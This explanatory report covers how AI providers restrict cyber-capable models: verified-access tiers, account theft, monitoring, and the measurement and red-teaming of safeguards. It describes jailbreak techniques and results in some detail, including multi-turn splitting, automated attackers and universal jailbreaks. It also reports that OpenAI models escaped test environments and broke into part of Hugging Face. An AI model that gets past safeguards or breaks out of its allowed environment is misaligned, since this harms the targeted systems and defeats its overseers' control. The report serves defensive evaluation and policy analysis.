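Approved users must also accept a policy against cyber abuse. It covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. The last case matters most to honest testers, who may have permission to test one server and be tempted to continue to the next.

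### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic first restricted a whole model, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing in April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, described this as a way to prepare defences before release. The aim was to give maintainers of critical software time to repair it before attackers had similar models. In June Anthropic said that a wider release needed very robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

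A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers and added the Mythos models, so a small company's security team could apply for a model previously reserved for a select group. By late November the tiers also included Claude Mythos 5.2. The public Fable models are not in the programme, but verified users need them less because they can use Mythos.

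| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating attackers | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
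| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Individuals who apply for Defense Access show a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. This is mostly paperwork that the hospital could finish in an afternoon, but the two-day wait is another reason to apply before an attack.

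Anthropic asks for much more from applicants for Red Team Access. A company's own red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems in order to find weaknesses, has to provide:

- proof of a security programme, for example a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year
- the name of the team and its leader, and roughly how many people are in it
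- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance
- evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report

An outside testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Specialized Access has the strictest review. Applicants must show permission to test critical systems and name the work they can't do in the Red Team tier. A company that only operates a power grid normally belongs in Defense Access.

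Higher tiers also have stricter security rules. Programs usually access Claude with an API key, a long password that works for whoever holds it. Defense Access requires new API keys at least every seven days and multi-factor authentication, which means a password alone is not enough to log in. From 15 December 2026 it will also require a phishing-resistant login method and stop accepting static or long-lived keys. The two higher tiers require organisations to use devices they control, restrict their outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. In Anthropic's developer console, workspaces with these tiers can't use API keys.

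Anthropic enforces some of these controls technically, including the limits on keys and seats. Every administrator counts towards the seat limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses its fuller access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. The organisation attests that it has most of the other controls, including background checks. An attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a customer who lied, but it doesn't stop a thief from exploiting a missing control.

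All tiers prohibit:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it
- physical damage
- extortion
- interference with elections
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

A team with Specialized Access may test the systems that run a power grid but may not use Claude to damage the equipment. Anthropic's usage policy and its safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, still apply in full. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with work that their tier allows.

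Approval normally covers only internal work, which includes independent bug bounty research. A firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply separately for each service it sells. It may then use Claude on a client's behalf if its staff review the results and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A product that lets customers prompt the model freely can't yet qualify. This is a serious restriction for security companies, but without it an unverified customer could get access by paying a verified company.

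### Whether small teams can get in

Both programmes admit individuals to their lowest tier, but neither lets them apply for a higher one. In August, OpenAI announced that both its tiers were open to approved individuals. By late November, it accepted applications for Red only from organisations, though some individuals may have access as an exception. An independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that a flaw is real now has no ordinary way to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

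Small companies have a better chance with Anthropic. A testing firm without an accreditation or a CVE credit can still apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and has public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates, and a recent test report, contract extract or client reference. A firm of five people could meet these conditions, but they would exclude most firms in their first year and a very good tester who works alone and has no CVE credit in the firm's name. Such limits will turn away some honest people, but anyone can register a company in a few days, and Anthropic would not learn much about applicants from a lower bar.

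The companies have also offered money. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. In October Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. These offers help a water company that can't afford the models, but they don't make a lone tester eligible for fuller access.

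Many small defenders may not need direct access. Anthropic lets some partners build Mythos into security products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. The risk is lower because the user can't ask the model for an exploit, and the partner deals with the approvals. This is probably the most useful form of access for a small clinic with no security staff. An analyst with an unusual malware sample would find it too limited, because the product handles only the tasks its makers planned for.

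The student defenders in the competition are a harder case. A student can apply to either programme as an individual, though OpenAI sets a minimum age of 18. Applicants must also describe their security work, and a beginner may have little to describe. If the public models block most practice, some beginners will learn on open-weight models, where no provider can see what they do.

### Stolen and misused accounts

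A verified account is worth more to criminals than an ordinary one, so they have more reason to steal it. An honest person can pass the identity check and still have the account stolen months later.

Stronger logins are the main defence. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a criminal who has only the password can't get in. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface can connect only from approved network addresses.

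Replacing API keys weekly gives only limited protection. A key stolen at a random point in its seven-day life will work for another three and a half days on average. The criminal ITPro described needed less than six hours to steal thousands of credentials with an AI coding tool. Anthropic's coming ban on long-lived keys is therefore an improvement.

Seat limits reduce the number of accounts that can be stolen or misused in one organisation. Suppose thieves take over 0.2% of verified accounts each year, independently of one another. The chance that an organisation with *n* accounts loses at least one is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. With 75 accounts this is about 14%, and with 1,000 it is about 86%. The limits do less to protect the programme as a whole. A hundred red teams with 75 accounts each would have 7,500 in total, and at the same rate thieves would take over about 15 a year.

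What a thief gains from a stolen account depends on its tier. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue still refused or failed to complete 98% of the advanced requests, so a stolen Blue account would have added little to a sophisticated attack. It might be more useful for conventional malware, which the test didn't measure. A stolen Red account would be far worse, because GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests. The best argument for having several tiers instead of one is that most defenders never need the most dangerous abilities, and thieves can't get those abilities from accounts that don't have them.

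Dishonest employees are harder to guard against, because they pass every login check. Background checks catch people with a record, and monitoring can catch unusual behaviour, though this is harder with a red team, whose normal work looks like an attack. If the organisation records which systems it has permission to test, a provider or employer could compare the team's targets with that list. Neither company's description of its programme gives figures on stolen or misused accounts, so there is no good way to tell how often these measures fail.

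The model itself can also go beyond what an honest user wanted, which identity checks don't prevent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. CyberScoop reports that approved customers then worried that something similar could happen while they tested their own companies' systems. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident to make the model better at following instructions about what it may touch. It also advises approved users to run such models in isolated environments, define which systems the models may touch, and have riskier actions reviewed before they happen.

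### What the provider can see

Since identity checks can fail, providers also want to monitor what verified users do. Providers see less when a customer reaches the model through another company's cloud, or when they have agreed not to keep the customer's data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit use of its more permissive models in both situations, because it could have less information about the user, their systems and their purpose.

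Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme, but organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models may use the programme internally without retention. Customers on Google Cloud's agent platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. The exception is a little uncomfortable because the customers Anthropic can observe least are using some of its least restricted models, and Anthropic has to rely on its earlier judgement that they deserved an exemption.

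OpenAI's programme and zero data retention require separate approvals. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Daybreak is also available through Bedrock, but in late November OpenAI listed only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber there.

Defenders have good reasons to dislike providers keeping their data. A malware sample from a hospital may contain patients' details, and a penetration test produces a list of a company's unfixed weaknesses. Anyone who broke into the provider's records would find both. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as an exchange in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. Anthropic's system for leaving the data in the customer's cloud, still in testing in November, could make this exchange more acceptable.

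This arrangement can quickly lose users' trust. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including safeguards against misuse, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some were angry because they feared their work would train models that would compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That is a reasonable use, and a provider could hardly run such a programme without it. But OpenAI's original wording was broader, and customers can't check which version the company follows.

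### Who decides

A few companies now influence who can use the strongest tools to defend computers. OpenAI raised this objection itself in April, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said it would decide who gets access using clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate those decisions over time.

Its later rules only partly fit that promise. An identity check is objective, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A well-known security company will do better on this criterion than a school district's only technician, although the technician may need the help more. Anthropic's list of evidence is more specific, so applicants can see what they lack. But Anthropic says that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval. It also says it may narrow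 or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a conflict of interest. Both sell their own security products, such as Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Daybreak tools, and both decide which other security companies may build on their restricted models. They have good safety reasons for controlling resale, but a competitor waiting for approval could reasonably ask whether safety was the only reason. An appeal to someone outside the company would help answer that question.

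Anthropic reviews all applications for Specialized Access, which covers the most sensitive work, in collaboration with the US government. This may be better than leaving the decisions to a company, because the government has intelligence about hostile groups that Anthropic lacks. However, it also means that a foreign government helps decide whether a European or Asian grid operator's testers can use the tool.

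If providers gave everyone the less restricted models, criminals would get them as soon as defenders did. If providers gave them to nobody, defenders would have only the public versions, while attackers used whatever they could download or steal. Choosing who gets access is hard to avoid while the safeguards on public models block so much legitimate work. The choice would matter less if classifiers became precise enough to allow ordinary malware analysis.

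## Testing the safeguards before release

Before releasing a model, a provider needs to know how often its safeguards would fail to stop somebody who wants malware, and how often they would obstruct somebody like the hospital's analyst. It can send the model thousands of prepared prompts and count the bad answers. It can also use red teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the provider can fix the faults. Providers publish many of the results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models.

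### Four measures

A test can measure four different things:

- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses or a classifier blocks.
- The violation rate is the share of test prompts to which the model gives a harmful and usable answer.
- Uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with the model and what they achieve with the tools they already have.
- The wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses or a classifier blocks.

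Suppose a model receives 1,000 malicious requests and refuses 700, a refusal rate of 70%. Of its 300 answers, 180 are useless because the code doesn't run or the advice is too vague. The other 120 would work, which makes the violation rate 12%, but for 100 of them a free tool would have done the same job. The model therefore gave attackers something new in only 2% of cases. If it also refuses 50 of 1,000 legitimate requests, its wrongful refusal rate is 5%. From the same results, a critic could accurately report that the model complied with 30% of malicious requests, and its provider that it gave real help with 2%.

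Uplift is the hardest of the four to measure because doing so requires a comparison. Ideally, two similar groups of people would attempt the same task, one with the model and one without. If 45 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 30 out of 100 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so providers often compare two models on an automated test instead.

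Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, compares Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%) on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model for Fable, had scored 8.8% in a Firefox test that CyberScoop reported in June. When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 its cyber capability tests, the classifiers consistently intervened and Opus answered instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

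This conclusion holds only for requests that the classifiers catch, and the requests in the capability tests were not disguised. The baseline is also another Anthropic model, so an attacker who had been using only free tools could still gain something from Opus.

### What is wrong with a single refusal rate

For several years, researchers tested models with collections of malware prompts and reported a single number, the share they refused. RMCBench, for example, has 473 prompts in 11 categories of malware, and the eleven models in the original study refused 28.71% on average. MalwareBench found that rewording requests as jailbreaks cut the rejection rate from about 61% to 40%. RedCode tests whether coding agents carry out risky actions in a sandbox. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

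In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (May 2026), Young and Moody argued that such benchmarks mix requests for ready-to-run software with requests for explanations. For example, a person might ask for a working keylogger, a program that records what someone types, or only ask how keyloggers work. An attacker who got the explanation would still have to turn it into a program. A combined refusal rate doesn't show which kind of request a model tends to refuse.

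To separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, Young and Moody took 3,133 prompts from four public collections and asked five language models to label each one CODE or KNOWLEDGE. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Alibaba. The label depended on what the user wanted to receive, so a request to "create" a plan counted as knowledge. Each prompt got the label that at least three models chose. The table shows the results.

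| Collection | Prompts labelled | Requests for code | Requests for knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 695 | 1,125 |
| AdvBench (harmful behaviours) | 520 | 130 | 390 |

After a final quality check, Young and Moody kept 1,554 code requests as their main test set and 388 knowledge requests for comparison.

Young and Moody's results only partly support their criticism of earlier work. They name RMCBench, MalwareBench and RedCode among the benchmarks that mix requests for code with requests for knowledge, but their judges found no knowledge requests in RMCBench or MalwareBench, and they did not label RedCode. They did find both kinds of request in CySecBench and AdvBench. The CySecBench result is more striking because they had already filtered its 12,662 prompts to keep those that seemed to ask for code, and 62% of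 the remaining prompts still asked for knowledge.

This mixture can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 90% of code requests and 10% of knowledge requests, and model B does the opposite. On the 1,820 CySecBench prompts in the table, their refusal rates would be:

A: (0.9 × 695 + 0.1 × 1,125) / 1,820 ≈ 41%

B: (0.1 × 695 + 0.9 × 1,125) / 1,820 ≈ 59%

Model B would look safer, although it writes the malware nine times out of ten.

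The judges agreed with one another very well. Young and Moody measure this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa is 0.876, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The vote counts imply that two judges picked at random agreed about 94% of the time, compared with about 51% if the labels had been assigned randomly in the same proportions.

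But agreement among the judges doesn't show that they were right, because no human experts labelled a sample for comparison and all five judges followed the same instructions with the same eight examples. The kappa also leaves out 645 prompts for which at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. Two judges failed on 98 of these, and the paper describes some majorities of only two votes, which would not meet its own three-vote rule. This probably makes little difference to the overall test set, since most of the prompts are easy to classify.

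A bigger limitation is that the labels describe the form of the answer, not how harmful it is. A program that locks a hospital's files and one that shows a rude message are both labeled code, and very good instructions can be more dangerous than a script that doesn't work. Young and Moody also leave it to a companion study to test whether models treat the two kinds of request differently. Their larger follow-up, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), extends the collection to 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests. A provider that uses either set can report separate refusal rates for code and knowledge requests, but it still has to check whether the answers work.

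### Scale AI's test of six models

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published on 24 November, describes a test that Scale AI's security team ran on six models in September. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

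The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Given this range among the closed models, the label "frontier model" is a poor guide to how strict a model's safeguards are.

The closed models may also have had classifiers around them, so the test doesn't show that open weights themselves caused the difference. A provider comparing its own model with these results would need to know which safeguards were switched on.

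Oathout and colleagues recommend a more detailed scoring system for red teams. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because the answer can make the request look more or less malicious than it is. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Working code scores higher than an explanation because the user only has to find a target, not write the code as well.

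The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. When a model writes a working scanner that finds weaknesses in software, Oathout and colleagues rate this as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical finding if the user named a target. If the request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method, even without code. This makes sense for judging the model's behaviour, but it isn't a pure measure of uplift, since a criminal who doesn't mention the target gets an equally powerful scanner and the failure is rated as less serious.

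The 1,849 prompts were all single messages that the model answered once, so the set leaves out attacks that spread a task over a conversation. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen older sets of malicious-code prompts, describes MOCHA, a 2025 benchmark that compared single requests with conversations that divided the same kind of goal among several messages. For one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the rejection rate was 54.1 percentage points lower in the conversations. Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having experts judge what it builds.

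The automated judge is a further source of error. If *v* is the true violation rate, *s* is the share of real violations that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as violations, then the reported rate *r* is:

r = s*v* + f(1 − *v*)

so that

*v* = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of violations and wrongly marks 1% of acceptable answers as violations. A reported rate of 44% would then mean a true rate of about 48%, while a reported rate of 1% would be consistent with no violations at all. The worst model would therefore still be much worse than the others, but the judge's mistakes could easily decide which of the best two ranks first. To rank those two, people would have to read the few answers in question themselves, which is feasible when there are at most 18.

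### Measuring the cost to legitimate users

A model can get a good refusal score by refusing nearly everything. For instance, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers these two models, cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. Scale's red teams test for this tendency by writing each topic in four ways and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

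Another good method is to run the same model with and without its safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. The two models share the same weights, so the comparison isolates the safeguards' effect on performance.

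OpenAI made a similar comparison for security work. With ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access tier for most verified defenders, it completed 92%. Many of the blocks under ordinary safeguards are probably intentional under OpenAI's policy, so the 2.4% figure doesn't translate directly into a wrongful refusal rate. But even intentional blocks are wrongful for unverified defenders who have an honest reason for asking.

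To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic from two older Opus models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real traffic is better than invented questions, although the sample can't include defenders who had stopped asking Claude because it kept blocking them. An advantage of the students' requests in the Scale AI study of wrongful refusals is that their purpose was known from the start.

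Ideally, a test would report both how often a set of safeguards allows harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. The best example in OpenAI's system card is from biology. SecureBio, an outside group, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. With both figures, readers can judge whether the extra protection was worth the extra refusals. The same pair of figures for malware would be very helpful.

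### Expert red teaming

Unlike a prepared set of prompts, human red teamers and some automated attackers adapt when a model refuses. Their results depend heavily on how much time they have and what they can see. Testers with ordinary access see only what a customer would, while "grey-box" testers also get some information about how the safeguards work.

Anthropic hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic judged one of these to be permitted defensive work. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit only because a second, less capable model supplied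 critical parts.

Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, these four cases involved little or no uplift. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but it is not a measured result. A fair check would give the second model the same tasks, testers and amount of time, without Fable.

10a Labs, another firm, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got no output that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies and got no working exploits in 24 scenarios with a known flaw. It also tried to extract information with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded with two of the dual-use ones.

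Anthropic's internal test is the most relevant to malware. A language model without refusal training plays the attacker and can call the protected model up to 400 times, learning each time whether a safeguard blocked it. The goals include working ransomware, large-scale data theft and programs that copy themselves. An automated check then determines whether the attacker achieved the goal in a sealed environment, so a convincing but broken program doesn't count. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

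OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms grey-box access to GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which let them look for weak points more systematically than a customer could. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock something the policies prohibit and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI measured that capability with ExploitBench.

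The second condition is sensible because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. But conventional ransomware takes less skill to write than the browser exploits in ExploitBench, so a jailbroken model could score badly on this benchmark and still be able to write a lot of ordinary malware.

OpenAI's own testers had even more access than the outside firms, including to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. They confirmed that previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on the benchmark. They also found some new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The outside firms apparently did not find these faults, which is a little reassuring because real attackers have less information than either group, but the faults did exist.

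Companies sometimes report automated testing in hours of computing time, which measure effort but are a poor guide to how good the testing was. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reports about 200,000 hours for one part of the work. That figure leaves out other parts, and newer attackers use computing time more efficiently, so the lower number doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less.

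In a bug bounty, unlike in hired red teaming, the provider invites outsiders to look for faults and pays only for those that meet its conditions. This can attract people with unusual skills whom the provider would not have thought to hire, and it costs little if nobody succeeds. But a failure rate is hard to calculate from a bounty because participants usually report only their successes. A lack of reports could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the reward was too small.

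### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before or around release. They have no product to sell, which makes their findings more credible than a provider's own, though they rely on providers for access to the models.

In the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations and improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks.

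The institute also tested the final launch version of Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours the institute's testers developed a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days they had extended it to some malicious tasks with several steps, but they did not get the model to complete long attacks. The institute described these as interim results from a compressed testing period and warned that the time taken doesn't measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models.

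Anthropic, meanwhile, said at launch that its internal and external tests had found no universal jailbreak. The two statements are compatible because a jailbreak can work on one kind of question without working on a whole class of harmful tasks. But someone who read only Anthropic's statement could easily have thought that nobody had got past the safeguards. CyberScoop noted at the time that the company had not said whether testers found partial jailbreaks.

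Less is public about CAISI's tests of Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in its July announcement that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the original safeguards, which somebody had just bypassed. CAISI's researchers may well have had good reasons for it, but other testers cannot check it because Anthropic's account gives no testing hours, number of attempts or violation rate.

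Some government tests measure a model's abilities rather than its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) used a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left any way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The institute had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model could do for an attacker who got past them, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

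### Testing the model or the whole system

The same distinction applies to the providers' own figures. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts in the September tests, but those tests covered the model without the classifiers that surround it in the public product. The 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which suggests a set of a few hundred prompts.

The improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% also needs careful interpretation, because automated attackers had written the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is a sensible way to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks. Even so, Astra might score well below 91.5% against a new attacker designed to defeat it.

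Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show why a provider should test the model both on its own and with its safeguards. Without the extra production safeguards, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Those requests covered many subjects besides malware. With the safeguards in place, the classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's cyber coverage test. A model that handles harmful requests less well may be safe enough behind strong safeguards, but there is less protection left when a classifier misses something.

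The table sorts the main results by what was tested.

| Test | Safeguards in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra | Refusal training only | 91.5% refused |
| UK AI Security Institute's network attack, GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards disabled | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs |
| Anthropic's exploit tests, Mythos 5.1 | Switched off | Working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of attempts |
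| Four private firms, Astra | Model and classifiers | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | Model and classifiers | No complete exploit from Fable alone |
| UK AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | Launch safeguards | Partial jailbreak, no complete long attack |

Even the tests in the lower half of the table leave some layers out. A red teamer with a special testing account presumably doesn't have to pass an identity check or risk losing the account after a hundred suspicious requests. An ordinary attacker has both problems, so in this respect the tests may make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

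It is also unclear how often Astra's layers fail together, because OpenAI tested refusals on jailbreak prompts but tested its misuse monitor on a separate set of examples from real traffic, past investigations and artificial cases. OpenAI could settle this by running the monitor on Astra's answers to the jailbreak prompts that Astra failed to refuse, and publishing the share that the monitor missed.

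### What a clean result proves

If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

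*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard doesn't fail in any of 1,000 trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3% for trials of that kind. At a rate of 0.3%, 10,000 similar requests from attackers would still lead to about 30 failures.

Smaller tests give much weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail. Gray Swan's automated attacker did not succeed on any of the 100 harmful questions, which puts the safeguards' failure rate below about 3%. For the 24 scenarios with known flaws, the same calculation only puts the rate below about 12%.

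The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. MalwareBench's 3,520 prompts, for instance, are based on only 320 originals. Suppose a tester writes 20 malicious requests and rewords each one 50 times, making 1,000 prompts. If a safeguard that stops one version always stops the other 49, the tester has in effect run only 20 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%. The correct limit is probably between those two figures, but it can't be calculated from the number of prompts alone.

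The same reasoning works for time. Assume that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour. Finding none in 74 hours, as Trajectory Labs did, would rule out with 95% confidence only an average discovery time of less than about 25 hours:

e^(−74/T) = 0.05, so T ≈ 25 hours

This model is crude, since testers learn as they go and attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers, but it gives a sense of scale. Seventy-four hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a criminal group can easily spend much longer.

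The failure rate measured in a test may be too low for an attacker who adapts, because the estimate assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible ways of making a request gets past the safeguards. A tester who tries 1,000 at random has a 37% chance of finding none that work. An attacker can instead learn from each refusal, search near the attempts that almost succeeded, and keep using a method once it works. The failure rate for that attacker could then rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

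Fable 5 shows how quickly a good test result can become outdated. Weeks after Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks, a jailbreak found after release led to US export controls on the model, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The pre-release tests may have been careful, but they involved a limited number of people and hours, and the release gave many more people a chance to try.

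Test results also apply only to the version tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The September results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are a reasonable starting point for judging the newer models, but a change to a model or its classifiers can fix one weakness and introduce another.

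## Watching accounts and acting on misuse

After a model's release, the provider can watch real attackers, not just the testers it allowed to attack the model beforehand. Monitoring usually comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but the provider can still close the account, warn the victims and catch similar attackers sooner. Monitoring can also uncover misuse that no single prompt would reveal.

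### Why providers look at whole accounts

A detector that is nearly useless for filtering single requests can still identify attackers when a provider applies it to many requests from each account. Suppose it marks 10% of an attacker's requests as suspicious, and 1% of an ordinary programmer's, so it misses nine malicious requests out of ten. If the provider checks 100 requests from each account and flags every account with at least five suspicious ones, it catches about 98% of the attackers and flags only 0.3% of the programmers.

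This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. In practice they would cluster on people such as malware analysts, whose normal work looks suspicious. The calculation also assumes that the provider knows which requests belong together. If the attacker's 100 requests come from ten accounts that nobody has linked, the chance that the provider flags any of them is below 2%. Providers therefore try to link accounts as well as requests.

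Attackers are rare, so most flagged accounts would still belong to innocent people, just as most flagged requests are harmless. A person or an automated system therefore has to examine each flagged account more closely before the provider bans it.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic described its procedure in August 2025. Classifiers flag individual exchanges while the model runs. For possible cyber misuse, a second system summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. Anthropic calls this hierarchical summarisation. It can use more computation than real-time screening because no user is waiting for the result. However, a summary of a long programming session may leave out the one detail that would reveal misuse.

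Human investigators take over the most serious cases and also look for cases themselves. They may start from a sudden jump in an account's activity, an internet address in another company's report, or a post on a hacker forum. If they confirm a violation, Anthropic can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Google also disables malicious accounts on Gemini.

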